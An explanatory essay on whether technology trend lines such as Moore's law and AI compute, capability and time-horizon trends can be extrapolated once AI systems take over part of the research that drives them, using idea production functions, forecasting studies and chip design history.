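# Extrapolating technology trends when AI speeds up the research that produces them

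## What is a technology trend, and what produces it?

A technology trend is a regular change over time in a measured property of a technology, such as the number of components on a chip or the price of a calculation. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. Engineers and economists have done this for computer chips for sixty years, and forecasters now do it for AI.

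A fitted curve doesn't model the causes of a trend, so it holds only while they continue as before. In AI they have started to change, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving the next AI systems, including some chip design, some of the search for better algorithms and a good deal of programming. Researchers disagree about whether a curve fitted before that change will still hold after it.

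### Moore's law and the straight line

Many technology trends are exponential, which means the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double.

The standard example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also makes more circuits come out defective, so at any date some number gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and reported that it had been rising by roughly a factor of two a year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected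 65,000 components by 1975.

Starting from a single transistor in 1959 and doubling every year gives 2⁶ = 64 components in 1965, close to Moore's 50, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975. On ordinary graph paper, the early points would lie almost flat along the bottom and the last few would climb steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so every doubling takes up the same height and the points fall on a straight line. A quantity A that starts at A₀ and has doubling time T follows A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/T), so log₂ A = log₂ A₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Extrapolating an exponential means extending this line.

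The trend had held ten years later, when Moore's *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) divided the growth into its sources. Of the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959, a factor of about 20 came from larger chips and a factor of about 32 from finer lines. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the silicon on isolation and wiring. Of the sixteen doublings, roughly 4.3 came from area, 5 from finer lines and 6.6 from cleverness. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking. But the newest memory design had little wasted space left, and he expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four. He therefore forecast slower growth, approaching a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

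The data points of 1975 gave no hint of that bend. Moore predicted it because he knew what the line was made of.

### The trends that forecasters extend for AI

*Chip price-performance* is the amount of computing that a dollar spent on AI chips buys. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, it has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. That growth was uneven. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, price-performance grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The underlying growth rate is uncertain because the data cover only twelve quarters and include one large jump, and the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent.

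*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the most advanced of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, and the compute bought per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year, which together give growth of about 5.2 times a year. Bigger budgets therefore account for roughly three quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, though this is a rough estimate because the figures don't cover exactly the same periods.

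*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. As a simple example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The broader estimates they collect are 3-fold, 3.5-fold and, most recently, 10-fold a year.

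The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into a single score. Its frontier, the best score so far, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the rate for models without that ability at 6 points a year.

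A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with 50% success. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, maintains the measure. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every 197 days over the full series and every 131 days for models since 2023.

Two of these measures need a closer look, because the way researchers build them affects what a bend in the line would mean.

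The ECI exists because single benchmarks wear out. Models reach full marks within a few years or even months, after which the test cannot tell a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale with the formula

score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α_b sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The researchers found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores. Models scored on several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. The scale has no natural zero or unit,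 so Epoch AI's published version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises linearly with the *logarithm* of training compute and closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The ECI therefore already behaves like a logarithm, and its points are not percentages. A steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to exponential growth. Growth would be superexponential, with an ever shorter doubling time, only if the number of points gained per year kept rising.

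Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Ho and colleagues modeled capability as C = k · log F + b, where F is training compute. They estimated k, the gain from extra compute alone, within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share one training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. The term b covers the capability that compute does not explain, and it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. But k differs a lot between families. Using k from the LLaMA 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from the LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. This uncertainty matters because AI's help with research would probably change this trend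 first.

### From research input to progress

Larger budgets and cleverer designs both come down to somebody spending effort. Economists describe the link with an *idea production function*, an equation that relates research input to the rate of progress. In words, the progress made this year depends on how much research goes on now and on how far the technology has already come. In symbols,

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

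where A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is research input, meaning anything spent to produce progress: researchers' time, experiments, computing power or money. The form comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues take it as their starting point for AI.

The exponent λ describes how well extra effort pays when everyone works at once. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress in a year; if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes what past progress does to future progress, and it is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

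growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as A rises, so a fixed team makes slower proportional progress every year. A's growth rate can stay constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A). The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research input.

That ratio, r = λ/β, is the *return to research*, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Cumulative input counts all the effort so far, because today's technology builds on past work. If cumulative input doubles every two years, the technology doubles every two years when r = 1, every year when r = 2, and every four years when r = 0.5.

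Steady growth in research input can produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale if the return to research stays constant. Someone who extends the line assumes that both will continue. For Moore's law, at least, the growth in research input required an enormous increase in the number of people working on chips.

Whether the bet is a good one depends on where the research input comes from. A quantity is *exogenous* if something outside the system sets it, and *endogenous* if the system itself does. The weather is exogenous to an ice-cream stall, because it affects sales but isn't affected by them. The interest on a savings account is endogenous, because it depends on the balance and then adds to it. If the number of AI researchers depends on how many people finish a doctorate and want the job, L is close to exogenous and a forecaster can project it separately. If AI systems do the research,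 L depends on A, and the forecaster has to project both together. The distinction is a matter of degree even without AI, because sales of current chips fund research on future ones.

### Where AI can feed back into its own inputs

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better synthetic data and better ways to use computing power while a model runs, which raises algorithmic efficiency. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research and design work that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML now do, which improves price-performance. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips, which raises the quantity of computing power. Chip production involves physical labour, so better AI contributes to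 it less directly than to software.

Moore anticipated the chip loop in his 1965 article, where he imagined "design automation procedures" that could turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without any special engineering. There is also a financial route, since a more capable model earns more revenue, which buys more chips.

These loops matter to anyone who extrapolates a trend in a straight line. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend, 0.55 capability units a year on their original scale, for three years. This gave a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. Slower growth in training compute could flatten the trend, and AI systems that contribute to AI research could steepen it. Almost all the data behind the 0.55 come from years when humans did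 nearly all the research, so it is unclear whether that rate will still apply once AI does a larger share.

### Three claims under one name

Much of the argument about this uses the term *recursive self-improvement*, which covers at least three different claims. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared how people use it. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to the improvement of AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. Whitfill and Cunningham decided against using the phrase as a technical term and chose to measure the strength of the feedback instead.

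Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four concepts. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. By that definition, AI has long had feedback loops, and so, arguably, have most technologies. *R&D automatability* holds when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Regulation or slow adoption could still delay actual automation. *Self-sustaining acceleration* holds when AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An *intelligence explosion* is stronger still and occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

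The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the loop may stall for lack of an input AI cannot supply. Davidson and colleagues, who are more inclined to expect acceleration, also argue that feedback alone does not guarantee it, since growth speeds up only if each doubling of inputs takes less time than the one before. Acceleration does not strictly need full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it can happen while a fixed number of human researchers keep working, if the feedback loops around them are strong enough.

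The three claims have very different consequences for a fitted trend line. Feedback that has always been present at constant strength is already included in the slope, so it gives no reason to redraw the line. Full automation would change the source of research input and could make progress much faster, but the speedup might fade. Only self-sustaining acceleration guarantees that a straight line will eventually underestimate progress. An upward bend is weak evidence of such acceleration on its own, because a surge in spending on chips or researchers would also bend the line.

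## What does extending a trend assume about research effort?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows how fast a technology improved, but not how much research effort the improvement took. That effort can grow enormously while the line stays straight.

### Moore's law from the input side

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They used the number of transistors on a processor as the output, which had doubled about every two years since 1971. They assumed it grew at a constant 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously (ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35).

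Research effort was harder to measure. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also did other research, they estimated the semiconductor portion from the share of each firm's patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided total spending by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree to get an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired. Dividing by wages also corrects for talent running out, since weaker researchers are paid less and so count for less.

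The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 per cent a year. Because chip density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity, defined as the growth rate per researcher, fell by a factor of 18. The published article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), gives the same figure.

The factor depends on whose research counts. A narrow definition, which also uses patents to discount the spending of specialist chip firms, gives 8, and a broad one gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects its growth from a start-up. Missing data on early firms could exaggerate the rise, so Bloom and colleagues limited this problem by including companies that have since declined, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Ideas borrowed from other sciences can't explain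 the fall in research productivity, because they would make chip researchers look more productive.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from an American economic policy institute, argues that it is no surprise that later doublings of chip density take more researchers. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and going from 32 million to 64 million naturally takes more people than going from one to two. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The proportional measure is still the right one for forecasters, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents constant proportional growth. But the objection does remove any reason to treat exponential growth as the natural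 default.

### Reading the return to research from two growth rates

Under the idea production function, a technology that grows steadily grows r = λ/β times as fast as research input. Writing g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_L for that of research input,

g_A = r · g_L

For chips, r is about 5 (35 / 6.8). Counting doublings gives the same answer, since density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so this ratio is the return to research as defined earlier. With the narrow definition of effort, r is about 7.3, and with the broad one it is about 4.6.

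Two steady growth rates determine the ratio λ/β but not λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits and partly because nobody agrees on another value. That makes β about 0.2 for chips, the smallest positive value in their study. They estimate 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and as much as 7.2 for corn yields. For the same amount of progress, the difficulty of finding ideas has therefore risen less in chips than elsewhere. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because firms added researchers so fast.

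The estimate that r is 5 also depends on a model in which the whole fall in productivity comes from the technology having advanced. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research to protect their market position. If that happened in chips, some of the extra effort did not increase density, and the return on the rest was higher than 5.

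### If the number of researchers had stopped growing

Suppose the industry freezes its research workforce, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2. L is now a constant, so the growth rate g = L^λ / A^β falls only because A rises. A grows at rate g, so A^β grows at rate β·g, and the growth rate shrinks at the same pace:

dg/dt = −β · g²

The solution, starting from a growth rate of g₀, is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

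With g₀ = 0.35, β·g₀ is 0.07, and the growth rate halves after about 14 years, when 0.07t reaches 1. Density after t years is (1 + 0.07t)⁵ times its starting value.

| Years after the freeze | Growth rate, frozen workforce | Density gain, frozen workforce | Density gain, old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 4.5-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 21% | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 15 | 17% | 36-fold | 191-fold |
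| 20 | 15% | 80-fold | 1,097-fold |

With a research team of fixed size, progress continues but permanently falls short of exponential growth. If the industry had frozen its research workforce in 1971, the same formula implies that transistor density would have risen roughly 1,000-fold by 2014, compared with the 3-million-fold gain from doubling every two years. A fixed team could sustain exponential growth only if β = 0, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a knife-edge case.

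Since β·g₀ equals λ·g_L, the halving time is 1/(λ·g_L). It depends on λ, which is uncertain, and on how fast research effort was growing before the freeze, but not on how fast the technology was improving. If λ is 0.75, β must be 0.15 to keep r at 5, and the growth rate takes about 19 years to halve.

### The statistical case for extending the line

Forecasters who extend trends usually know nothing about research effort, but their forecasts still do well. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how well such forecasts do, using yearly cost data for products including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals.

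An ordinary regression line treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead described each technology as a *random walk with drift*:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. A shock stays in the level permanently, so the best forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the drift for each year ahead. They estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

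K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast runs. With m = 5, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and at twenty years the second is four times the first.

To test this they used *hindcasting*, making forecasts from each past date with only the previous six years of data. The 53 technologies yielded 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once it was corrected for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Without that correction, the formula underestimated the squared errors by about half. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. At longer horizons, where data were scarcer, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

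The method assumes that each technology's drift is stable. Farmer and Lafond tested this by varying m, the number of years of past data used to make each forecast. If drifts changed over time, a short window would work best because older data would be misleading. Instead, errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, as one would expect if drifts were stable. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and their own data include several clear examples, but they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

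This is good evidence for trend extrapolation, but the test covers only technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which to drop.

Under the random walk, a change in research effort can also go undetected for years. Farmer and Lafond estimate the typical yearly shock to transistor costs at 0.24 in logarithmic terms. If we roughly assume that chip density is about as noisy, the frozen workforce in the table above would leave density 0.25 below trend after five years, while accumulated shocks would typically amount to 0.54. The shortfall would not exceed the typical accumulated shock until about nine years after hiring stopped.

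### Time or effort?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted past costs for 62 technologies. Under one of them, a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, regardless of research effort. Under another, *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, a rough proxy for the effort invested. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did almost as well, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons.

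Wright's law, which includes effort, barely beats Moore's law, which does not, and the economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why. Suppose cost falls by 10 per cent a year and cumulative production grows by 20 per cent a year. Then cost also falls as production to the power −0.5, and both laws fit the same data perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the exponents in Wright's law were close to the ratio of the two rates, as Sahal's argument implies. The two laws make different predictions only if production growth changes pace. If it slowed to 10 per cent a year, Moore's law would still predict that cost falls by 10 per cent a year, while Wright's law would predict 5 per cent.

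The data contain few such episodes. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much for any technology in their database. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested the same two laws and found that their forecast errors had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases. Successful hindcasts therefore can't show whether time or effort drives progress, because effort rose steadily over time.

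### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem with inflation. By the early 1970s, their statistical models showed that higher inflation was associated with higher output, and some people concluded that a government could sustain a boom permanently by keeping inflation high. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models could not support that conclusion, however well they fitted past data.

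In one of his examples, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether customers want more of their product or everything is getting dearer, so they raise output a little whenever prices rise by more than they expected:

output above normal = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose average inflation stays at 2 per cent and so does expected inflation. A statistician finds that each extra point of inflation goes with s extra units of output. If the government then aims for 6 per cent, sellers come to expect 6 per cent and the extra output disappears. The constant term in the old equation depended on expected inflation staying at 2 per cent, and the data from the low-inflation years would not have shown this.

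The *Lucas critique* is that a fitted coefficient summarises how people behaved under one regime and may not hold under another. The drift μ of a technology trend can have the same problem. If μ = r·g_L, the fitted slope includes g_L, the growth rate of research effort, and extending the trend can hide the assumption that g_L stays constant, even though it depends on decisions by firms and governments.

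Lucas thought the argument applied fully only to judging the effects of new policies. He thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, where forecasters can keep refitting their equations. He did not apply it to technology, and in a footnote he suggested that a random walk, the model Farmer and Lafond adopted, probably describes technological change well. Extending the critique to technology trends also requires assuming that research effort is a large part of what sets the drift. Bloom and colleagues' evidence makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

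Defenders of extrapolation can reply that these trends have continued through many changes in the conditions behind them. The cost of solar modules strayed far from its trend early in this century, yet it still fell by an average of about 10 per cent a year from 1980 to 2013. Moore expected one of his three sources of progress to be nearly exhausted after 1975, and progress did slow, but the new pace then lasted for decades. Farmer and Lafond argue more generally that each technology has its own history of causes and effects, but that long-term trends are consistent even when we don't know that history.

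The reply is strong against the claim that each new production method or market shock will break a trend. It is weaker against the claim that a lasting change in the growth of effort will. Production in Nagy and colleagues' data kept growing roughly exponentially despite other changes, and the number of chip researchers kept rising too. The record shows that trends survive many disturbances while effort keeps growing, but it contains few cases where the growth of effort changed for good.

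### What the premise requires

A steady trend can depend on growing research effort. For chips, effort had to double about every ten years to keep density doubling every two. A one-time increase in effort does not change the slope permanently. Suppose the number of chip researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing at 7 per cent a year. With λ = 1, the growth rate of density would jump from 35 to 70 per cent a year, fall to about 47 per cent after ten years and eventually return to 35. Density would end up at 32 times its level on the old trend, which is five doublings, or ten years, ahead of schedule.

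A lasting change in the *growth rate* of research effort does change the slope. If workforce growth rose from 7 to 14 per cent a year and stayed there, density growth would rise to about 47 per cent a year after five years and 56 per cent after ten, eventually approaching 70 per cent. Extending the trend therefore assumes that research input keeps growing at its past pace and that r stays constant.

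Extending a trend also assumes that research input grows independently of the technology's own progress, which is already not quite true of chips. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew so fast because computers have so many uses that demand for better chips kept rising, which means that progress in chips helped to pay for more research. Moore's law still held because research effort kept growing at about 7 per cent a year, whatever the reason. If the feedback had strengthened over time, through demand or through design software, effort would have grown faster and progress would have risen above the trend.

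The faster research input has been growing, the sooner a change in that growth affects the rate of progress. In a field where input doubles every year, g_L is about 0.69. If input stopped growing, progress would slow to half its old rate in about 17 months and to a third in about three years, assuming λ = 1.

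## Did computers that help design chips already bend Moore's law?

Chip engineers have relied on computers for half a century. Their tools improved partly because each generation of chips gave them faster computers, while the number of chip researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year. Moore's law therefore involved a feedback loop long before language models were used in chip design, yet growth in transistor counts did not accelerate.

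### What each tool took over

Designing a chip means turning a description of what it should do into the patterns that a factory prints on silicon. In the 1960s people did most of this by hand.

Circuit simulation replaced the prototype. Engineers used to test a circuit by building a copy from separate components and measuring it, but a benchtop copy is a poor guide to a circuit a fraction of a millimetre across. SPICE, a program that Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson developed at Berkeley in the early 1970s, calculates a circuit's voltages and currents by solving its equations in small time steps.

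The Mead-Conway method was a set of rules more than a program. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox published it in a 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They reduced the factories' long lists of layout rules to a short one, with widths and spacings given as multiples of a single length. Designers no longer had to know a factory's process in detail, and they could often move a layout to a finer process by shrinking that length. Simple, explicit rules also made it easier to write software that drew and checked layouts.

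*Logic synthesis* spread through the industry from the late 1980s and took over the choice of gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR. The designer writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage registers, and the software turns this code into connected gates. *Place and route* software then decides where everything sits and draws the wires.

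### How much work the tools saved

The best-known measurement comes from the chip industry's joint forecast of the technology it would need. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (ITRS, 2003) estimated that designing a low-power, 4.9-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser cost $20.1 million with the methods of 2003 and would have cost $629.8 million without the innovations of the previous ten years. The 2011 edition estimated that the hardware design of a 48.9-million-gate chip for portable devices cost $25.7 million and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations made since 1993.

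The calculation behind these figures is simple:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates one engineer designs in a year) × yearly cost of an engineer and their tools

The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that an engineer designed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 125,000 in 2003. At those rates, the organiser chip took about 39 engineer-years with the new methods and would have taken 1,225 with the old ones, with each engineer-year costing roughly half a million dollars. The ratio of the two costs, 31, is the ratio of the two productivity figures, and the 2011 ratio of 300 arises in the same way, so the savings are not independent evidence of what the tools achieved. No one would have paid $7.7 billion to design a phone chip, and the ITRS acknowledged that without better methods companies would have had to settle for chips with less valuable content.

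"Design technology", the roadmap's name for what made the difference, includes more than software. The 2011 edition lists each innovation with its effect on productivity, and multiplying the effects together by type gives this division:

| Source of the gain in hardware design, 1990–2011 | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing finished circuit blocks | 18.5 | 51% |
| Software for layout, checking and higher-level modelling | 5.0 | 28% |
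| Filling chips with many identical processor cores | 2.0 | 12% |
| Engineers who take a block through every design step | 1.6 | 9% |
| All together | 300 | 100% |

The division is rough because reusing blocks on a large scale requires good software. It also starts in 1990, after SPICE, the Mead-Conway method and the first synthesis programs, so it leaves out some of the largest savings.

The underlying data are thin. *DAC 2011* (2011), by the consultancy Semico, reports that people at a design conference that year said the roadmap's famous cost chart rested on one company's inputs and a single design. Semico objected that many firms nevertheless treated the chart as representative of the whole industry. A Japanese working group had put designer productivity in 1999 at 6 to 12 times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. The ITRS attributed the difference to different kinds of chip and different design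 methods. The productivity growth rate is probably more reliable than the level, but the published rates are also inconsistent. The 2003 edition gives 39.6 per cent a year from 1990 to 2003, but the figures in its own table imply 30 per cent. The 2011 edition gives 31.2 per cent a year for the longer period, which matches its table.

### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that its design tools were improving too slowly. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, warned in 1997 that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 per cent a year but design productivity by only about 20 per cent (Foster, 2013, *Why the design productivity gap never happened*). An account in the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put the growth in chip complexity at roughly 60 per cent a year. If those rates had continued for ten years, a chip that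 used all the available transistors would have needed 5 to 18 times as many engineers.

Foster concludes in his title that the industry never felt the effects. In *Out of the verification crisis*, Siemens attributes this to better design automation and a market in ready-made circuit blocks. Siemens sells design software, so it has an interest in the first explanation, but the roadmap's table supports both.

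The industry also hired more people. Collett (2010), in *The rise and fall of productivity*, argued from more than ten years of measurements that designers' output was rising but not as fast as the complexity of the chips, and that design teams kept growing. Some of that growth doesn't show up in the roadmap's model, which gives about 40 engineer-years of hardware design for both the 2003 chip and the 2011 chip, although the second had ten times as many gates. But the 2011 chip needed another $14.1 million of software, and the ITRS's 2001 edition had already reported that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers, who check that a design works, as design engineers.

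Foster (2017), in *Trends in Functional Verification*, showed design productivity rising by five orders of magnitude since 1985, but he compared the number of engineers with all the transistors that factories produced. This measure mostly reflects manufacturing volume, because a design that sells a billion copies counts a billion times.

### Which part of chipmaking set the pace

The gap is evidence that manufacturing drove Moore's law. The ITRS defined the gap as the number of available transistors growing faster than designers' ability to use them meaningfully. Manufacturing made more transistors available through finer lithography (printing patterns with light), new materials and better yield (the share of chips that work). Design determined how many of them ended up in useful products, and at what cost.

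The ITRS design group wrote in all three editions that investment in manufacturing processes far exceeded investment in design technology. The group had reason to want more money for design, so its complaint is not neutral evidence, but it agrees with Moore's 1975 breakdown, in which larger chips and finer lines together contributed more than cleverness.

Design and manufacturing also have different limits. Design software searches for good arrangements among more possibilities than it can check, so more computing power helps directly. Manufacturing has to make a physical process work within the limits of physics and materials. A faster computer can help choose experiments, but it can't move a wafer through the factory more quickly.

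Computers did contribute to manufacturing. Light blurs the smallest patterns, so engineers use simulation to adjust the mask, the stencil that carries the pattern, until the printed shape is close enough to the intended one. The 2011 edition of the ITRS describes this correction, along with simulations of how tiny variations in doping affect transistors. Design techniques also began to substitute for shrinking. The ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) lists several, including error-correcting codes for memory and layouts that allow for double patterning, in which the factory prints one layer in two passes. Design software therefore had some effect on density, but manufacturing mainly determined how fast density increased.

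### Is the feedback already in the trend line?

One argument for trusting the old trend line is that it already includes the growing contribution of computers. Sales of each chip generation paid for better design tools, the tools made engineers more productive, and growth stayed exponential throughout. On this view, AI is the latest design tool and gives no reason to expect a different trend.

The idea production function makes the argument precise. Suppose tools multiply the work of each researcher by A^φ, where A is the level of chip technology. The exponent φ is an elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when chips improve by 1 per cent. Write H for the number of human researchers and β₀ for how quickly ideas would get harder to find if tools never improved. With λ = 1,

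growth rate of A = H · A^φ / A^β₀ = H / A^(β₀ − φ)

The historical record shows only the difference β₀ − φ, which is the β of about 0.2 derived from Bloom and colleagues' data. The line would look the same if β₀ were 0.2 and tools gave no help as it would if β₀ were 0.5 and φ were 0.3. In the second case, computers help more every year, but the line stays straight because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the help does.

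Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in money, and the ITRS cost model suggests that design tools improved much faster than spending on them. In the model, tools cost $99,301 per engineer in 1990, and that cost rose by 3.9 per cent a year, more slowly than pay. Most of the improvement in tools therefore appears in the data as higher research productivity, which offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

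If φ stays the same, the argument is right. The roadmap's own plans show how much new automation the old trend required. The 2011 edition expected hardware designers' productivity to rise 79-fold, from 1.2 million gates a year to 95 million by 2025. The last step on the list was an "executable specification", a description of the system from which software could design and validate it automatically. An AI that designs chips from written requirements would have arrived about on schedule. The pressure to automate also remains. *The EDA Primer* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, cites a Siemens estimate that AI chips demand far more engineer-hours than the incoming workforce can supply. AI may fill that shortage without changing the trend.

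The argument fails if AI raises φ, and because β is small, even a small rise would be enough. The table assumes a current β of 0.2, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year and a 7 per cent annual increase in the number of researchers.

| Rise in φ | New β | With researchers growing 7% a year | With a fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | growth stays at 35% | growth slows |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | growth climbs towards 70% | growth slows, half as quickly |
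| 0.2 | 0 | growth keeps speeding up | growth stays at 35% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | growth speeds up faster still | growth speeds up |

In the second row, the change is slow. After ten years, growth reaches 47 per cent a year and density is 1.8 times what it would have been on the old trend line. The last row shows self-sustaining acceleration.

According to ITRS figures, software made hardware designers about 5 times as productive between 1990 and 2011, while density rose about 1,450-fold. That gives a rough φ of 0.22 for design (ln 5 ÷ ln 1,450). φ was probably lower for chip research as a whole, since most of the money went into manufacturing. To reach the third row, AI would have to add about as much to all chip research as twenty years of software added to design alone.

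That is a high bar for a design assistant but not for AI that replaces researchers. Davidson and colleagues suppose that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. If AI did all of it, and AI labour grew in proportion to chip technology, φ would rise by 0.6, three times what is needed. The same ratio (0.6 ÷ 0.2) gives their estimate that the return to research is about 3 for human thinking alone. This calculation assumes that the other 40 per cent, such as equipment and test wafers, doesn't limit progress.

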